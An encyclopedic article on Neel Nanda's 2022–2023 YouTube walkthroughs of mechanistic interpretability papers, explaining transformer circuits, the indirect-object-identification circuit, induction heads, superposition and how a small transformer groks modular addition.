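# Neel Nanda's YouTube walkthroughs of mechanistic interpretability papers, 2022–2023

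## The first video: reading "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (October 2022)

Neel Nanda is a researcher in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out the computations inside it. In October 2022 he began recording long, mostly unscripted YouTube videos in which he reads through a research paper on screen and comments on it, alone, with a fellow reader or with the paper's authors. The first, from 14 October, lasts nearly three hours and covers "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", a dense paper that Nanda had helped write at the AI company Anthropic. Most of what he explains in the video depends on a few facts about how language models are built.

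Training a neural network produces a very large collection of numbers, the network's parameters, but no explanation of what they do. In an interview with Filan (2023), Nanda compared the field's task to recovering source code from a compiled program, which is hard for people to read. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes an ambitious version of this aim: a complete specification of the network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode. This work depends on what Nanda (2024), in the talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*, called the field's core hypothesis, that networks learn algorithms people can understand, even though training doesn't reward them for making those algorithms legible.

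Nanda told Filan that he works on mechanistic interpretability partly because he finds it fun. He also expects AI systems to reach or surpass human level, and thinks it may be hard to tell whether such a system is doing what its makers want or has learned to deceive them. Wiblin, introducing a later interview with Nanda, says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

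### What a transformer is made of

Modern language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens in the models discussed here). At every position, it predicts the next token using only the token at that position and the ones before it.

The model keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each position. It starts out as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that stands for that token. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its output to it. At the end, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

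Two kinds of component do the reading and adding. Attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) process the information at each position separately. Nanda's example for Filan was the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". Attention heads gather the fragments of the name at the token "Tower", where MLP neurons detect the combination and supply "Paris". Later heads then carry "Paris" to the last word, where the model uses it to predict the next one. Part of this account was Nanda's prediction rather than a finding, but it fairly illustrates how heads and MLPs divide the work.

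### The paper and Anthropic's own videos

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, published by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues on 22 December 2021, is about how to break a transformer language model into parts that a person can understand one at a time. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable task. Earlier researchers had found circuits in image models, but nobody had made a comparable effort for language models. The team began with the smallest cases it could find, transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. GPT-3, by comparison, had 96 layers and used both attention and MLPs. Leaving out the MLPs simplified the algebra, but the team had also made much less progress in understanding them, and called this a major weakness of the work.

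"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" lists Nanda second of 25 authors and marks him as a core research contributor. According to its contribution statement, Chris Olah led the project, developed the foundational ideas and drafted the text. Nanda analysed the small models with Olah, improved the team's thinking on how attention heads combine, and made "major pedagogical improvements" to the draft. He told Filan that Olah, Nelson Elhage and Catherine Olsson had done far more of the work than he had.

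Alongside the paper, Anthropic's team released a YouTube playlist of informal videos it had recorded about its early thinking. Several sections of the paper open with a link to the video on the same material. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread's *Transformer Circuit Videos* page, viewers should treat the videos like talks on early results at a research group meeting, errors are "very possible", and the polished paper has superseded the first couple. *Transformer Circuits*, an Alignment Forum post about the release, recommended the whole playlist as a way into the research. Someone working on the sequel replied that the paper covered roughly the first half of the videos. Spoken explanation was therefore part of this work from the start, but it came from researchers who were still forming their ideas and was mainly for people already in the field.

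### Where a head looks and what it copies

Standard descriptions of an attention layer concatenate the results of all its heads into one long vector and multiply that by one large output matrix. This is mathematically the same as splitting the matrix into blocks, one for each head, multiplying each head's result by its own block, and adding all the products to the residual stream. The concatenated form suits the hardware better, but the sum is more useful for studying one head without first understanding the others, because it shows that the heads in a layer work independently and their outputs add.

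An attention head uses four matrices to move information from source positions to a destination position. W_Q turns the destination's residual stream into a query, and W_K turns each source's residual stream into a key. The better a key lines up with the query, the higher that source's attention score, and softmax converts the scores into weights that add up to one. W_V turns each source's residual stream into a value. The head averages the values using those weights, and W_O writes the average back into the destination's residual stream.

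Write x_d and x_s for the residual streams at destination and source, and A(d, s) for the weight that the head gives the source. The whole procedure then comes down to two lines:

score(d, s) = x_dᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_s

what s adds at d = A(d, s) × (W_O W_V) x_s

The four matrices affect a head's behavior only through the products of pairs. Doubling every number in W_K and halving every number in W_Q would leave the head's behavior unchanged, so a key or a query has no meaning by itself. Elhage and colleagues built their two main objects from these products. The QK circuit determines where a head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it copies from there and how that affects the prediction.

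The second line also shows that the destination affects only the weight A(d, s). This weight scales the vector (W_O W_V) x_s from each source, but the vector itself is the same for every destination.

To read these objects in terms of words, one follows paths that begin at an input token and end at an output score. The simplest path belongs to a transformer with no layers, which embeds a token with a matrix W_E and at once unembeds it with a matrix W_U. Such a model can see only the current token, so the best that W_U W_E can do is approximate a table of which token tends to follow which, with "Obama" scoring high after "Barack". Add one layer of attention heads and the output becomes a sum of paths:

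logits at d = W_U W_E t_d + Σ_h Σ_s A_h(d, s) × (W_U W_O W_V W_E) t_s

Here t indicates the token at each position, the sums run over heads h and sources s, and each head has its own W_O and W_V. The first term is the direct path from the current token. Every other term is a path from an earlier token through one head to the scores for the next token. If one records the attention weights from one run and holds them fixed in a second, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, and linear functions are among the easiest to break into parts.

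Nanda told Filan that one multiplies everything out because the middle of the network is the wrong place to look for meaning. In his example, a model maps 50,000 tokens to a vector of 500 numbers and then expands them again, and those 500 numbers are "heavily compressed nonsense". The input tokens and output scores do have meaning, so one interprets the path between them.

A two-layer model also has paths that run through one head and then another, and the number of paths grows very quickly as layers are added. Nanda told Filan that expanding every path is not a reasonable way to interpret a network, and that the point is to find the few that matter. MLPs are a harder obstacle because their activation function is nonlinear, so one cannot multiply through it. They hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many attention heads interact with them, so Elhage and colleagues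 estimated that their method could cover less than the remaining third.

In two-layer models, a head in the second layer can use the output of a head in the first. Elhage and colleagues distinguish Q-, K- and V-composition, according to whether the earlier output feeds the later head's queries, keys or values (Nanda claims some credit for the names). The main use they found for composition was the induction head, which continues a repeated pattern. In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024), Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky proved that a one-layer model can't do this unless it is exponentially larger. Elhage's team later found a bug in the software behind its diagram of composition. The corrected diagram still showed the composition that forms induction heads, and it showed more composition in that model than the original had.

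### Why "keep in bay" comes out of the same head

A head's QK and OV circuits, when multiplied out to the tokens, are each a table of about 2.5 billion entries, with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Elhage and colleagues searched the tables of their one-layer models for the largest entries and interpreted the results as skip-trigrams, patterns of three tokens in which an earlier token and the current one together make some next token more likely. For example, when "Israel" appears earlier in the text and the current token is "K", one head makes "nes" more likely to come next, as in "Knesset". Most heads used much of their capacity for copying, which made an earlier word more likely to appear again where it would fit.

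"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also reports a regular kind of mistake. Suppose one head learns the phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", which often have other words after "keep". The head should make "mind" more likely when the current token is "in", and "bay" more likely when it is "at". Through the QK circuit, both "in" and "at" learn to attend back to "keep". Through the OV circuit, attending to "keep" makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely. This effect is the same for either current token, so the head also makes "bay" more likely after "keep in" and "mind" more likely after "keep at".

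In an example with invented numbers, "in" gives "keep" an attention weight of 0.8 and "at" gives it 0.6. At full attention, the OV circuit for "keep" adds 5 to the score of "mind" and 4 to the score of "bay".

| Text so far | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| keep … in | 0.8 × 5 = 4.0 | 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 |
| keep … at | 0.6 × 5 = 3.0 | 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 |

The head raises "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" as well as the correct phrases, and in this case it favours "mind" over "bay" after "at". Other weights would change the sizes but not the ratio between the columns, which is 5 to 4 in both rows. Elhage and colleagues generalise this by saying that the head has to express a function of three tokens, f(a, b, c), as a product f₁(a, b) × f₂(a, c), where a is the source, b the current token and c the prediction, so neither factor depends on both b and c.

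A model could avoid this error by using a separate head for each phrase, or by having the direct path from "at" make "mind" less likely. But heads are scarce, and Elhage and colleagues thought the error was probably a good tradeoff for the model. They did not measure how much it reduces prediction accuracy or how far it persists in larger models. They valued it as an early example of explaining a model's failure from its weights. The output "keep in bay" alone would have given little evidence of the cause.

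### The recording of October 2022

By the autumn of 2022 Nanda had left Anthropic and was doing research on his own, including a project on how small networks learn modular addition. He had previously studied at Cambridge, done several research internships and worked under Olah. He spent much of his remaining time helping other people enter the field. That work included a software library for examining language models, a list of open problems and a 33,000-word explainer. He told Filan that he had been annoyed at how many things he had to learn for himself. Early in 2023 he joined DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

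The walkthrough was part of that teaching work. In *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the post that announced the video, Nanda calls the paper the coolest he has ever had the privilege of working on, but also "very long and dense and at times confusing". So he recorded himself reading it and saying what came to mind. He wanted to point out which parts readers undervalue and which waste their time, say which results he thought do or do not replicate, and explain what people find most confusing. Authors rarely mark sections of their own papers as skippable, and even more rarely say in print which of their findings they doubt.

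Nanda made the video in one take, without preparation, as something he could do in the evening when he had little energy for anything else. This explains its length and probably its looseness. He presented it as an experiment in communicating research, much easier to make than a paper, but said it might be a total waste of time if it wasn't clear enough. A few videos later, in *A Walkthrough of In-Context Learning and Induction Heads*, he judged the ratio of effort to usefulness "way better than writing papers" and urged other researchers to try the format.

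In a disclaimer accompanying the announcement, Nanda wrote that the paper was a team effort, especially by Olah, Elhage and Olsson, and that he no longer worked for Anthropic. He said the views were his own and that he did not necessarily expect the other authors to agree with any particular remark. The video therefore presents one well-placed author's off-the-cuff opinions ten months after publication, not authoritative corrections to the paper. Where he doubts a result, he relies on his judgement rather than new experiments.

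### What Nanda would have people read now

In his 2022 reading list, *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers*, Nanda told newcomers which parts of the paper to study and which to skip, and the second version (2024) repeats this advice nearly word for word. He wants readers to engage deeply with the residual stream, paths between meaningful things, the separation of QK from OV, skip-trigrams and their bugs, and induction heads. He says they should first understand transformers well enough to program a basic one from scratch. He has heard that the video works best after reading the paper.

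Nanda would let people skim or skip the eigenvalues and tensor products, because they have "the worst effort per unit insight of the paper". Elhage and colleagues use tensor products to write a head as A ⊗ W_O W_V, a compact way of saying that the attention weights mix positions while the OV matrix acts on the content at each position. A reader who has understood that in words loses little by skipping the notation. They use eigenvalues to detect copying. If the OV table sends some combination of tokens to a positive multiple of itself, those tokens raise their own scores, and by this measure 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying. But as Elhage and colleagues point out, a table whose eigenvalues are all positive can still lower the score of some token it is supposed to copy. They reached the same view of the heads by looking through the tables directly.

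Nanda's one caveat in the 2024 list is that the paper "somewhat overstates" how fully one can understand tiny attention-only transformers. He credits this point to Buck Shlegeris, a critic of some of the paper's claims. Elhage and colleagues had written that no algorithmic mystery remained in the one-layer model, and that one could read its skip-trigrams directly from the weights. A small example with four-token texts shows the problem. The first token is A or B, the second is C or D, and the third is always Q. The fourth is T if the first two are A and C or B and D, and F otherwise.

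Skip-trigrams cannot solve this. Each one lets a single earlier token raise or lower the score for T relative to F, and the model adds up these effects. Let a, b, c and d be the effects of A, B, C and D. Then a + c and b + d must both be positive, so a + b + c + d is positive. But a + d and b + c must both be negative, so the same sum is also negative, which is a contradiction. Yet a one-layer transformer with two heads can solve it. One head attends to B whenever B is there and writes nothing, and otherwise attends to C or D and writes T for C and F for D. The other head attends to A whenever A is there and writes nothing, and otherwise attends to C or D and writes F for C and T for D.

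The trick relies on the softmax, which makes attention weights add up to one. More attention to B therefore leaves less for C, so the effect of C depends on what else the text contains. Elhage and colleagues mention this dependence in a footnote but do not follow it up. One can still describe skip-trigrams as competing for attention, but reading the table one entry at a time will mislead, since a large entry may do nothing when a stronger competitor is present. The example does not show how often trained language models use this trick.

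The criticism undercuts the claim to have fully understood the one-layer model. It doesn't affect the algebra of heads and paths, or the "keep in bay" bug, which depends only on a source token passing the same information to every destination. Nanda never considered the one-layer result the most valuable part of the paper. He had told Filan in 2023 that the circuits it found were secondary to the framework, which gave people a principled way to start studying a transformer.

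## Walkthroughs with co-readers and authors: IOI, induction heads and superposition (November–December 2022)

After the first video, Nanda made three more walkthroughs in 2022, all with guests. Three authors discussed their own work, then an outsider read a paper Nanda had co-written, and then a collaborator joined him for a paper neither of them had written.

### "Interpretability in the Wild" with three of its authors

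In the video of 7 November, Nanda discusses a paper published that month, *Interpretability in the Wild*, with Kevin Wang, Arthur Conmy and Alexandre Variengien, all of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences like "After John and Mary went to the shops, John gave some milk to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI).

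Nanda had given the team feedback on the paper but was not an author. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, he called the work "maybe the third example" of a well-understood circuit in a real model, and said he wanted to understand it better by making the video. Part 1, about an hour long, covers the paper's themes and what the four found most interesting. In Part 2, for viewers who want more, they read through the paper together and discuss the circuit and the methods in detail. Nanda's own picture is missing because of problems with the filming, and he tried some amateur editing to shorten the recording.

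### How the model gets from "John" to "Mary"

Deleting a component and seeing what breaks is one way to find out what it does, but even a simple prediction draws on many abilities at once. Activation patching narrows the search by using two prompts that differ only in the point of interest. In *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, Nanda's example is "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and "Babe Ruth plays the sport of". The researcher runs the model on both prompts, copies an internal value from the Jordan run into the Ruth run, and checks whether the answer moves from baseball towards basketball. A component that only represents the topic of sport has the same value in both runs, so copying it changes nothing.

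Wang and colleagues paired each IOI sentence with one containing three unrelated names, such as "After Alice and Tom went to the shops, Sam gave some milk to", which has no single right answer. They also restricted the copying to chosen routes, such as from one head to the output without passing through other heads, and called this path patching. They measured the logit difference, which is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". It averages 3.56 in the intact model, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". If patching a head shrinks the difference, that head was helping to pick the right name. The team started at the output and worked backwards, looking at each stage for the earlier heads that influenced the ones they had just found.

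They ended up with 26 heads of seven types. In the order in which the model uses them, on the sentence about the milk:

| Type of head | Position where it acts | Attends to | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | "and" | first "John" | records that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | second "John" | first "John" | signals that the name is a repeat and where it first stood |
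| Induction | second "John" | "and" | sends the same signal, using the previous token head's record |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | final "to" | second "John" | steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | raises the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | final "to" | varies | takes over if the name movers are missing |

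The name movers copy whatever name they attend to, regardless of its grammatical role, so the model's choice depends entirely on where they attend. The S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries so that they attend less to the repeated name. They mostly pass on where that name first appeared, rather than which name it was. When Wang and colleagues altered the information about the position of the first "John", the logit difference fell almost as far as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. It hardly changed when they replaced the repeated name with another in the same position.

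*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes a mistaken description of the circuit by GPT-5, which says the S-inhibition heads lower the score of "John" directly. In the circuit Wang's team found, these heads act one step earlier, on attention. GPT-5 also wrongly credits the IOI paper to Anthropic.

### How much the 26 heads explain

To test the whole circuit, the team replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over the three-name sentences. The average keeps what those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, but removes the information about which name. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. "Mary" went from about 35 times as probable as "John" to about 22 times.

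That is a good score, but the team left every MLP running, and the model can't do the task at all without the MLPs after the first layer. A high score also doesn't mean that the list of heads is complete. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed.

The IOI researchers had good reason to worry that their circuit was incomplete. When they removed all the name movers at once, they expected the model to fail, but the logit difference dropped by only 5% because the backup heads had taken over. So they added a harder test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The two did behave alike when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole types of head. But a search for the worst case found sets where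 the two differed by 3.09, nearly as much as the original effect, so the model has some way of doing the task that the 26 heads don't account for.

The explanation did help the team predict a failure. If the model works by detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should make it fail. When the team added a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before John hands over the milk, the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John instead lowered the figure to 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the increase. The team admitted that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

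In his 2022 list, Nanda called this the most detailed example he knew of a circuit that can be studied closely, and thought it especially good for showing how interpretability researchers can fool themselves. By 2024 he still got "a ton of value" out of thinking about the circuit and replicating it, but was less sure that the paper itself was worth reading closely. He suspected that the team had optimised it for acceptance at a conference, found its discussion of completeness uninteresting, and recommended a coding tutorial instead. The 3.09 is still worth looking up for readers who take that advice, because it is the best available measure of what the paper's account of the circuit leaves out.

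By then, Nanda also saw little value in further manual work of this kind on small models. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the IOI task, though, because the answer is a single token, the sentences are easy to vary, and there is a known circuit to compare against.

### The projects and the backup heads

Nanda posted the video with a long list of ideas for further research. His own suggestions were mostly new tasks to analyze in the same way: three-letter acronyms, turning names into email addresses, choosing pronouns, and counting the objects in a sentence. Variengien's addressed gaps in the paper, such as what the MLPs do in IOI and what the negative name movers do in ordinary text. He marked several as hard or as manageable without much background. Conmy suggested studying GPT-Neo, a model of the same size that seemed to do IOI by combining MLPs, and how the circuit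 develops during training.

A later project by Callum McDougall, Conmy and Cody Rushing gave a good answer to at least one of these questions. They studied one of the two negative name movers across ordinary text. According to the 2024 list, this head mainly lowers the score of a word that earlier layers are predicting when that word already appears in the text. This also explains part of the backup effect. Removing the heads that predict "Mary" lowers its score, but the negative heads then suppress it less, which offsets part of the loss.

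Commenters on the video discussed the rest of the backup effect. Wang and colleagues had guessed that it came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network so that it learns not to depend on any one part. One commenter recalled that GPT-Neo had been trained without dropout, which would make it a natural test of this guess. Another pointed out that Conmy says in the video that GPT-Neo seems to have some backup heads anyway.

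A third commenter had run an experiment on GPT-Neo, using a string of random tokens followed by the same string, and found four heads in one layer that attended as induction heads do. Removing one of them made the model's predictions worse, while removing any of the other three made them better. But once the first head was gone, removing the other three made the predictions worse too. The commenter had the impression that models trained without dropout also compensate for removed heads, but less. In his 2024 list, Nanda agrees that this happens without dropout, citing later work at Google DeepMind, so the paper's guess cannot be the whole explanation.

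### Induction heads with Charles Frye

On 22 November Nanda posted a reading of the second paper in Anthropic's series on transformers, with Charles Frye of the machine learning course Full-Stack Deep Learning. Nanda had co-written the paper. Nanda hoped the video would make sense to people who had not read the paper, but expected it to be more useful to those who understood transformers and had read "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits".

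Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, ask how much of a language model's ability to learn from the text in front of it comes from one simple mechanism. One of their illustrations is the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where "Mrs" is followed twice by "Dursley" before "Mrs Potter" appears. Treating each word as one token, the mechanism goes like this:

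1. At "Dursley", a head in an earlier layer attends one word back and records in the residual stream that the previous word was "Mrs".
2. When "Mrs" turns up again, an induction head in a later layer searches for a position with that record. It finds "Dursley", attends to it and raises the score of "Dursley" as the next word.

This mechanism works for any two words, so the same pair of heads can repeat a name that did not appear in training. One layer is not enough because the key at "Dursley" would then come only from "Dursley" itself. It would contain no information about the "Mrs" before it, so a search for "the word after Mrs" would have nothing to match.

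Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. Early in training the gap was under 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction error). It then rose to about 0.4 within a short window and stayed there, in models of very different sizes. A gap of 0.4 means that the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, and a bump appeared in the training curve. Over this period the model got better at predicting repeated names like "Dursleys" and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", as one would expect if it had begun to predict that patterns would repeat.

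All this could still be a coincidence of timing, so the team changed the architecture. They let each head blend the key at every position with the key of the position before:

new key at j = σ(α) × key at j + (1 − σ(α)) × key at j − 1

Here σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. The key for "Dursley" now includes some of the key for "Mrs", so one layer can do what normally takes two. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, which they otherwise barely have, and larger models developed it sooner. In a more direct test, the team removed heads from small trained models. Attention-only models lost nearly all their in-context learning without their induction heads.

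Olsson and colleagues did not run that last experiment on their largest models, because of the cost. For those models, their evidence was the timing and some suggestive examples, such as a head in a 13-billion-parameter model that copies random sequences and also helps to translate between English, French and German. So they rate their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong for small attention-only models, but medium and merely correlational for large ones.

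In both versions of his list, Nanda tells readers to study the definitions, the argument from timing and the translation examples, and to skip "all the rigour", which he thinks goes "way overboard". This saves a lot of time, but the part he would skip includes the experiments that change the architecture and remove heads, and the case for cause rather than coincidence rests on them. He also thinks people make too much of the finding that induction heads form at about the same point in every model, since in his own preliminary experiments the timing depended on the learning rate and on how the model represents position. By 2024 he had moved the paper to the "bonus" part of the list. He writes that the idea of induction heads remains essential but came from the earlier paper, and that nothing important has properly built on this one.

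Nanda and Frye got only partway through, and according to the post, a more technical Part 2 was already "in the works". It probably never came out. The index of posts on Nanda's site lists only Part 1, though it also omits several of his other walkthroughs.

### Superposition with Jess Smith

Nanda posted the last walkthrough of the year, *A Walkthrough of Toy Models of Superposition*, on 27 December. It covers another Anthropic paper, but one he did not help write. He read it with Jess Smith, who had helped edit his reading list. Nanda says the video keeps mostly to high-level ideas, and he offers a second part on the details if viewers want one. Smith also edited the recording, which had sound and connection problems.

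Only people close to the work could have supplied Conmy's remark about GPT-Neo and Variengien's list of holes in the IOI paper. An author reading alone easily forgets which steps are hard, so it helped that Nanda could explain the induction heads paper to Frye, who knew the field but not the project. The walkthrough with Smith had no author present, so there was nobody to ask what the team had tried and dropped. But neither reader had a result to defend, and the superposition paper may have needed an insider less than the other two because its main idea fits in a model small enough to work through by hand.

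Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wanted to know why single neurons so often respond to several unrelated things. Their hypothesis was that networks store more features than they have dimensions, by giving them directions that overlap a little. A feature here is a property of the input, such as the presence of a particular name. To test this, they trained a tiny network to squeeze a list of features x into fewer numbers h and then recover it:

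h = W x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is an adjustable offset. Each feature is zero with a set probability, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features are always active stores only the two most important. As the features become sparser, it begins to store the others too, at first in pairs that point in opposite directions.

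An even smaller case, with two equally important features and a single dimension, shows why this helps. The network could store the first feature and always guess the average for the second, or it could store both as h = x₁ − x₂. In the second method, it reads a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second. If the first is 0.8 and the second is zero, then h is 0.8 and the ReLU recovers both exactly. If they are 0.8 and 0.5, then h is 0.3, and the network wrongly recovers 0.3 and 0. This interference happens only when both are active. If each is active with probability p, independently of the other, the average squared error is p/3 − p²/4 for the first method and p²/3 for the second.

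| How often each feature is active | Error, storing one | Error, storing both |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| Half the time | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| One time in ten | 0.031 | 0.003 |

Storing both works better when each feature is active less than four sevenths of the time, and much better when the features are rare. Most of what a language model might need to recognise is rare. For example, almost no text mentions any given person. The ReLU is essential because without it, a first feature of 0.8 would also produce a reading of −0.8 for the second. Linear versions of the network therefore never showed superposition, however sparse the features were.

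Elhage and Hume's team warned that it was "very unclear" how much of this carries over to real networks. Nanda's main criticism in 2024 was also that they study only toy models, though he acknowledged that this is clear from the paper's title. He still called the paper "absolutely foundational", and recommended reading the opening sections closely and skimming the later geometry. For real models, he pointed to a study he had supervised. It found some neurons that respond to a single thing, such as French text, but also evidence that models detect compound words like "social security" using many neurons that each respond to several things.

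If features don't line up with neurons, researchers need another way to find them. Many turned to sparse autoencoders, extra networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a very long list. Recent work has weakened the case for using them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as sparse autoencoder features, and traced circuits through the neurons directly. This does not refute superposition, because a model can use few neurons for a given task and reuse each of them for other tasks. The finding also concerns only the MLPs. The residual stream has no neurons, because it has no activation function to favour one set of directions over another, so the toy model's account of crowded features there is unaffected.

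## Code replication and author interviews (2023)

All four walkthroughs of 2022 started from a finished paper on the screen. On 12 March 2023 Nanda and Jess Smith posted a recording of themselves rebuilding a paper's results in code. Both had worked on the paper, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). It describes how a small transformer does a kind of addition and uses this to explain grokking, in which a network that has long since memorised its training examples suddenly learns to solve new ones. In June and August Nanda interviewed researchers about two other papers they had written, with three videos on each.

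### Training a model on camera

The task is addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but still failed on the others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

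Part 1 of the replication trains such a model from scratch. According to the chapter list in *A Walkthrough of Reverse-Engineering Modular Addition* (Nanda, 2023), the first five minutes introduce grokking. The next thirteen or so cover choices that a paper describes in a paragraph: the task, the fraction of pairs to train on, the model and the optimiser. Training starts at 17:51 and the results come at 32:55. In between, Nanda and Smith discuss model size, what mechanistic interpretability is, and the "slingshot mechanism", a rival account in which an anomaly in the optimiser causes grokking and no explicit penalty on large weights is needed. In the paper's experiments, networks did not grok without such a penalty (weight decay) or another form of regularisation.

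In *Paper Replication Walkthrough*, Nanda says the other two parts analyze the trained model and then follow its circuit through training. He published the code with the videos and called the format an experiment. A separate three-part series from April 2023 reads through the same paper in the format of the earlier walkthroughs, so a viewer looking for "the grokking walkthrough" may find either series.

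### How the network adds 50 and 80

The network treats each number as an angle. Pick a whole number k and let w = 2πk/113, so that the number a becomes the angle wa. Adding numbers then means adding angles, and because 113 steps make a whole number of turns, the subtraction of 113 happens by itself. The procedure has three steps:

1. The embedding turns the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
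2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the sum:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

   and add up the results for several values of k.

Step 3 is easy for a network, since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the weights can store. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies one input by the other. The network approximates the multiplication with its attention weights and nonlinear neurons.

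Take 50 and 80, which add up to 130. At c = 17 the remaining angle is w × 113, a whole number of turns, so the cosine is exactly 1 whatever k is. No other answer gives exactly 1, but with a single k some come very close. The model that Nanda's team studied most closely used five values of k, and the wrong answers that look good at one of them look bad at another:

| Answer c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
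|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

With k = 14 alone, 25 would almost tie with 17. With all five, the nearest rivals are 33 and 1, at about half the score of the right answer. (The table weights the five values equally, which the real network did only roughly.)

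The paper tests whether the network relies on the sines and cosines found in it, since it would be easy to read too much into them. Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines, and the loss (the prediction error) rose by only 3%. When they deleted everything in the output except the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest of the output was slightly hurting the predictions. When they instead removed from the MLP's activations the ten directions that carry these sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from random guessing, so the network needs those frequencies.

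### Why it groks

Once they knew the algorithm, the team could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They defined two progress measures. Restricted loss measures how well the network does when only the five key frequencies are kept in the output. Excluded loss measures how well it does on the training data when those frequencies are removed, which shows how far it still depends on memorising.

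For the first 1,400 passes the network memorises the training data, and excluded loss falls along with training loss. From then until about pass 9,400, training and test loss change little, but excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall as the network shifts from memorisation to the algorithm. Weight decay probably drives this shift, because the algorithm needs smaller weights. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000 the network sheds the rest of the memorised solution. Test loss drops suddenly only in this last phase, after the network has built the circuit.

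These measures are seriously limited as a warning system because computing them requires the key frequencies, which the team got from the finished network. The measures also can't predict when the jump will come, as the team acknowledges in the paper. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes progress measures as typically derived at the end of training and applied retrospectively, and grokking as the setting where they have worked most completely.

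The explanation itself has held up well. According to the survey, Varma and colleagues (2023) recast it as a competition between two circuits, one of which is more efficient under weight decay. They used this account to predict two effects that nobody had yet seen and then confirmed both, which is better evidence than fitting one training run. The effects were "ungrokking", where a network that has grokked goes back to failing on unseen examples, and "semi-grokking", where a network generalises late and only in part.

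In *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, Nanda lists his own paper as "bonus" reading and says that nothing important has properly built on it. He still considers it one of the most rigorous pieces of reverse-engineering. He recommends studying the main claims and the algorithm and skimming the evidence, preferably in the interactive notebook, whose graphics he thinks are much better than the printed ones.

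### Wes Gurnee on finding neurons

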